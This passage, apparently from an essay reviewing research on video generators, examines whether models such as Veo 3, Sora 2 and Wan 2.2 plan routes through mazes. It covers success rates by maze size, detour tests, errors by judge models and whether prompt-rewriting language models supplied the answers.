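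Counting the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard and each clip had a chance $p$ of success, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.78$$

gives a $p$ of only about 0.14. The average chance would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. In a separate example, a grey mouse had to walk through a maze to a piece of cheese, and two of twelve clips succeeded.

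Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *MMGR*, gave Veo 3 a harder set of 240 mazes, from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 cells, with five clips for each. A program that checked the pixels accepted 3.67% of the clips. It accepted none from Sora 2 or Wan 2.2. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Veo's clips, it passed between 39% and 52% of them, depending on the difficulty and type of maze. According to the paper, Gemini missed moments at which the moving square slipped through a wall. People agreed with the pixel check on about 96% of the Veo clips they looked at. (An appendix attributes the 3.67% to Gemini's verdicts, but rates of 39% to 52% cannot average 3.67%.)

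The other tests may have the same problem, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge in SVBench. If it misses a square passing through a wall, it may also miss a hand passing through a table to reach a pen.

Sora 2's clips often looked like a search. By Gemini's count, the square backtracked or tried several paths in 40% to 77.5% of them, depending on the set of mazes. But the square reached the target in only 10% to 25%, and the maze changed in 45% to 67.5%. A generator can reproduce the hesitation and backtracking of a search without keeping track of where the walls are. How often Sora 2 alters a maze seems to depend on the test, though. *Reasoning via Video* (2025), which covers five types of maze and puzzle, gives it scores of 95.2 to 97.2 for maze fidelity.

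The most complete figures on success by maze size come from the elf-and-gift mazes, where Newman and colleagues found that the first few denoising steps determine the route. The elf has to cross a grid without stepping on frozen-lake cells. The table gives Wan 2.2's success rates as percentages.

| Grid | Clips picked at random | Two most promising early routes finished | The same, with several clips in a row |
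|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 6 × 6 | 14.9 | 55.1 | 88.5 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.9 | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 22.5 |

Route length mattered much more than the number of obstacles. On 8 by 8 grids, route length had a correlation of −0.81 with success, while the share of lake cells had almost no correlation with success. With the best early routes selected, Wan 2.2 reliably solved mazes that needed up to nine steps, but it solved fewer than 10% of those that needed 13 or more.

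This limit may come more from the length of the clips than from planning. Wan's clips last five seconds, and Newman and colleagues suspect that the elf runs out of time. They let it continue by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. On routes of 10 to 13 steps, success rose from 16.4% to 67.3%. But their program chose which clip to continue, picking a valid one that had brought the elf closest to the gift, so the program was partly responsible for keeping the elf moving toward the gift on long routes.

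### When the direct way is blocked

A few of the mazes closely resemble the test with a gap in the wall, because the elf has to move away from the gift to reach it. Newman and colleagues designed them to isolate particular difficulties, and tested Wan 2.2 on them.

| Maze | Steps needed | Successful clips | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift close by, nothing in the way | 1–2 | 60% | Gift moves, or elf takes a wrong path |
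| Mostly lake, with one narrow corridor | 3–7 | 69% | Elf steps on the lake |
| Gift close by, behind a lake cell | 4–5 | 6% | Elf steps on the lake |
| Gift two cells away, behind a wall of lake (4 × 4) | 8 | 29% | Gift moves |
| Gift two cells away, behind a wall of lake (6 × 6) | 12 | 0% | Gift moves |

The routes in the second and third rows have similar lengths, but the elf succeeded in 69% of clips when it could follow a corridor and in 6% when the gift was close and the way around led in another direction. The elf can follow a corridor just by staying on open ground, but to make a detour, its first step must depend on the positions of both the gift and the lake. Wan 2.2 usually didn't manage this on these mazes. In more than half of the failures, the elf walked straight over the lake toward the gift, so the generator had evidently represented the target, but the obstacle didn't change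 the route.

There were only four mazes of this kind and two of the 8-step kind, so the exact rates mean little. For instance, the longer detour succeeded more often than the shorter one, which is odd. The successful detours are also hard to interpret, because routes vary a great deal from seed to seed, and on a grid of sixteen cells some will reach the gift by accident. One way to test whether the gift guides the elf would be to move only the gift and keep the lakes and seeds the same. If the elf still ended up on the old cell about as often, the gift had not been guiding it.

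The most common failure on the 8-step detour was that the gift slid toward the elf, which happened in 80% of the failed clips. In other hard mazes, a second elf appeared next to the gift and took it. Newman and colleagues say that the model keeps to the intent of the task while breaking its rules. A less generous reading is that, because the generator works on all the frames together, it can settle on a last frame in which the elf touches the gift, as the prompt asks, and then fill in whatever motion leads there. The clip would then end as the prompt describes without the elf pursuing the gift.

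Nor do these clips suggest that the generator has a goal of its own, because the prompt specified the outcome.

Characters in more realistic scenes also pursue a suitable target but ignore an obstacle. When Wiedemer and colleagues prompted Veo 3 to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, the person used a tool in eleven of twelve clips. The tool passed through the glass in ten of those eleven.

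Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, left the obstacle out of the prompt. The opening picture is a robot's view of a kitchen, with a large table and a high stool in the way. The prompt is an instruction to go to the coffee machine and get the paper towels. In a correct clip, the robot goes around the table, moves the stool aside and uses a mechanical gripper, not a human hand. In Sora 2's clips of this type, paper towels appeared from nowhere, an object moved without anyone touching it, and a dog walked through a closed glass door.

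Sora 2 scored 0.768 out of 1 on planning tasks, such as choosing a tool or changing a light bulb, and 0.537 on tasks about space and motion, which include the kitchen task. The gap fits the idea that generators are better at reproducing the usual steps of a task than at showing only actions the scene allows. This evidence is weak, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave partial credit for each criterion a clip met, and the benchmark has only 72 prompts for 24 kinds of task.

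### Maze solutions in the training data

Videos of people and computers solving mazes are easy to find online, so a generator has probably seen many square grids with a line or a figure moving through them. Unfamiliar designs are therefore a better test. In *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025), Sora 2 solved some square mazes but failed on hexagonal and circular ones, solving 13.3% overall. Reliance on familiar examples would explain this, though routes through hexagons and circles may also be harder to draw. Veo 3 solved some irregular mazes that Wiedemer and colleagues had drawn by hand, which is evidence against copying whole solutions. It could still have been recombining parts of examples, because a model that had learned to continue along an open corridor could do so in any maze.

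Some researchers now train video generators on solutions they supply. *Reasoning via Video* further trained a version of Wan 2.2 on puzzles made for the paper. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) generates mazes with standard algorithms, computes the shortest path through each, and renders that path as a training video. A program can then check whether the path in a generated clip is connected and stays within the walls.

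High scores after this kind of training would show that a generator can learn to draw legal routes. They would be poor evidence that it pursues a goal, because the start and the target are always in the same two opposite corners in both the training and test mazes. A model could learn to go from one corner to the other along open cells without representing the target at all. Moving the target to another cell would show whether the model heads for the target or for the usual corner.

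These results also don't show whether a generated character prefers a shorter route when it has the choice. The mazes that Cai and colleagues used have only one path from start to target, so the character never has to choose between a short route and a long one, the choice that made the infant experiments informative. The elf often has several routes, but Newman and colleagues accepted any valid one.

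### Who worked out the answer?

Google's programming interface for Veo passes each prompt through a language model before the video generator receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues disclose this and treat the two as a single system. They suspect that the language model supplied the solution in some cases, such as a 4 by 4 Sudoku that Veo 3 completed in about two-thirds of twelve clips. Cai and colleagues tested Veo 3, Sora 2 and Wan 2.2 on 300 Sudoku puzzles in two sizes and found no correct clip. This result is also a reason for caution about the claim by Liu and colleagues that Sora 2 showed real algorithmic ability when it placed question marks in a Sudoku grid and moved numbers around.

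To find out whether the language model also solved the mazes, Wiedemer and colleagues gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. It could not solve them reliably, and this sensible control makes it likely that Veo 3 found the routes itself. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text characters, and in tests by Cai and colleagues the later Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.33% of mazes as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore failed at least partly because it had difficulty reading the pictures. A newer language model may read them better, so testers would have to repeat the control for each new generator.

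The problem is worse for SVBench and MindWorldBench, because a language model can work out the action from the text alone. Given a prompt in which a woman can't reach a pen and a boy is watching, it can easily add that the boy picks up the pen. If the prompt says a man believes his keys are in the left-hand box, it can add that he opens that box. Removing the action from the submitted prompt doesn't help if the company's software puts it back. Commercial services took the top places in both tests. Their video models may well be better, but some of the lead could come from rewritten prompts.

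Prompt rewriting might also explain why two models did better on SVBench's harder prompts. The prompts come in three levels of difficulty, and the hard ones leave out cues such as gaze. Hailuo and Kling did worse with fewer cues, but Sora 2 Pro improved from 73.8% on the easy prompts to 79.4% on the hard ones, and Veo 3.1 from 66.6% to 75.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger social reasoning, and add that extra cues give a model more to get wrong in a short clip. But a language model that rewrites the prompts may also fill in more of the story when the prompt is shorter. Testers could check this by running an open generator on their own computers, with both the original prompts and versions expanded by a language model.

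Tong and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to Sora 2, which can speak an answer as well as draw one. Comparing the two kinds of answer gives indirect evidence of which part of the system solved a problem. On one standard set, the spoken answer was right 98.9% of the time and the answer written in the last frame 75.7%, and the working shown in the video was seldom correct throughout. Tong and colleagues suggest that a language model that rewrote the prompt may have solved the problems. The lower score for written answers would then reflect the video generator's trouble with drawing text.

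On puzzles about geometry, such as where a reflected ray of light will end up, the answer drawn in the video was instead right more often than the spoken one. The drawn answer, decided by majority vote across frames, was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the spoken answer and 35.1% for the best of three language models given the same puzzles. In one puzzle, about which arcs join up, the drawn answer was right 68% of the time and the spoken one 12%. If a language model had solved the puzzle first, it could have included the answer in the speech too, so the video generator probably found the answer by drawing here.

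The elf's routes are also unlikely to come from a language model. Newman and colleagues ran open generators on their own hardware and published the exact prompt, which contains no directions. With the same prompt and maze, different seeds produced very different routes, so the text cannot have determined where the elf went.
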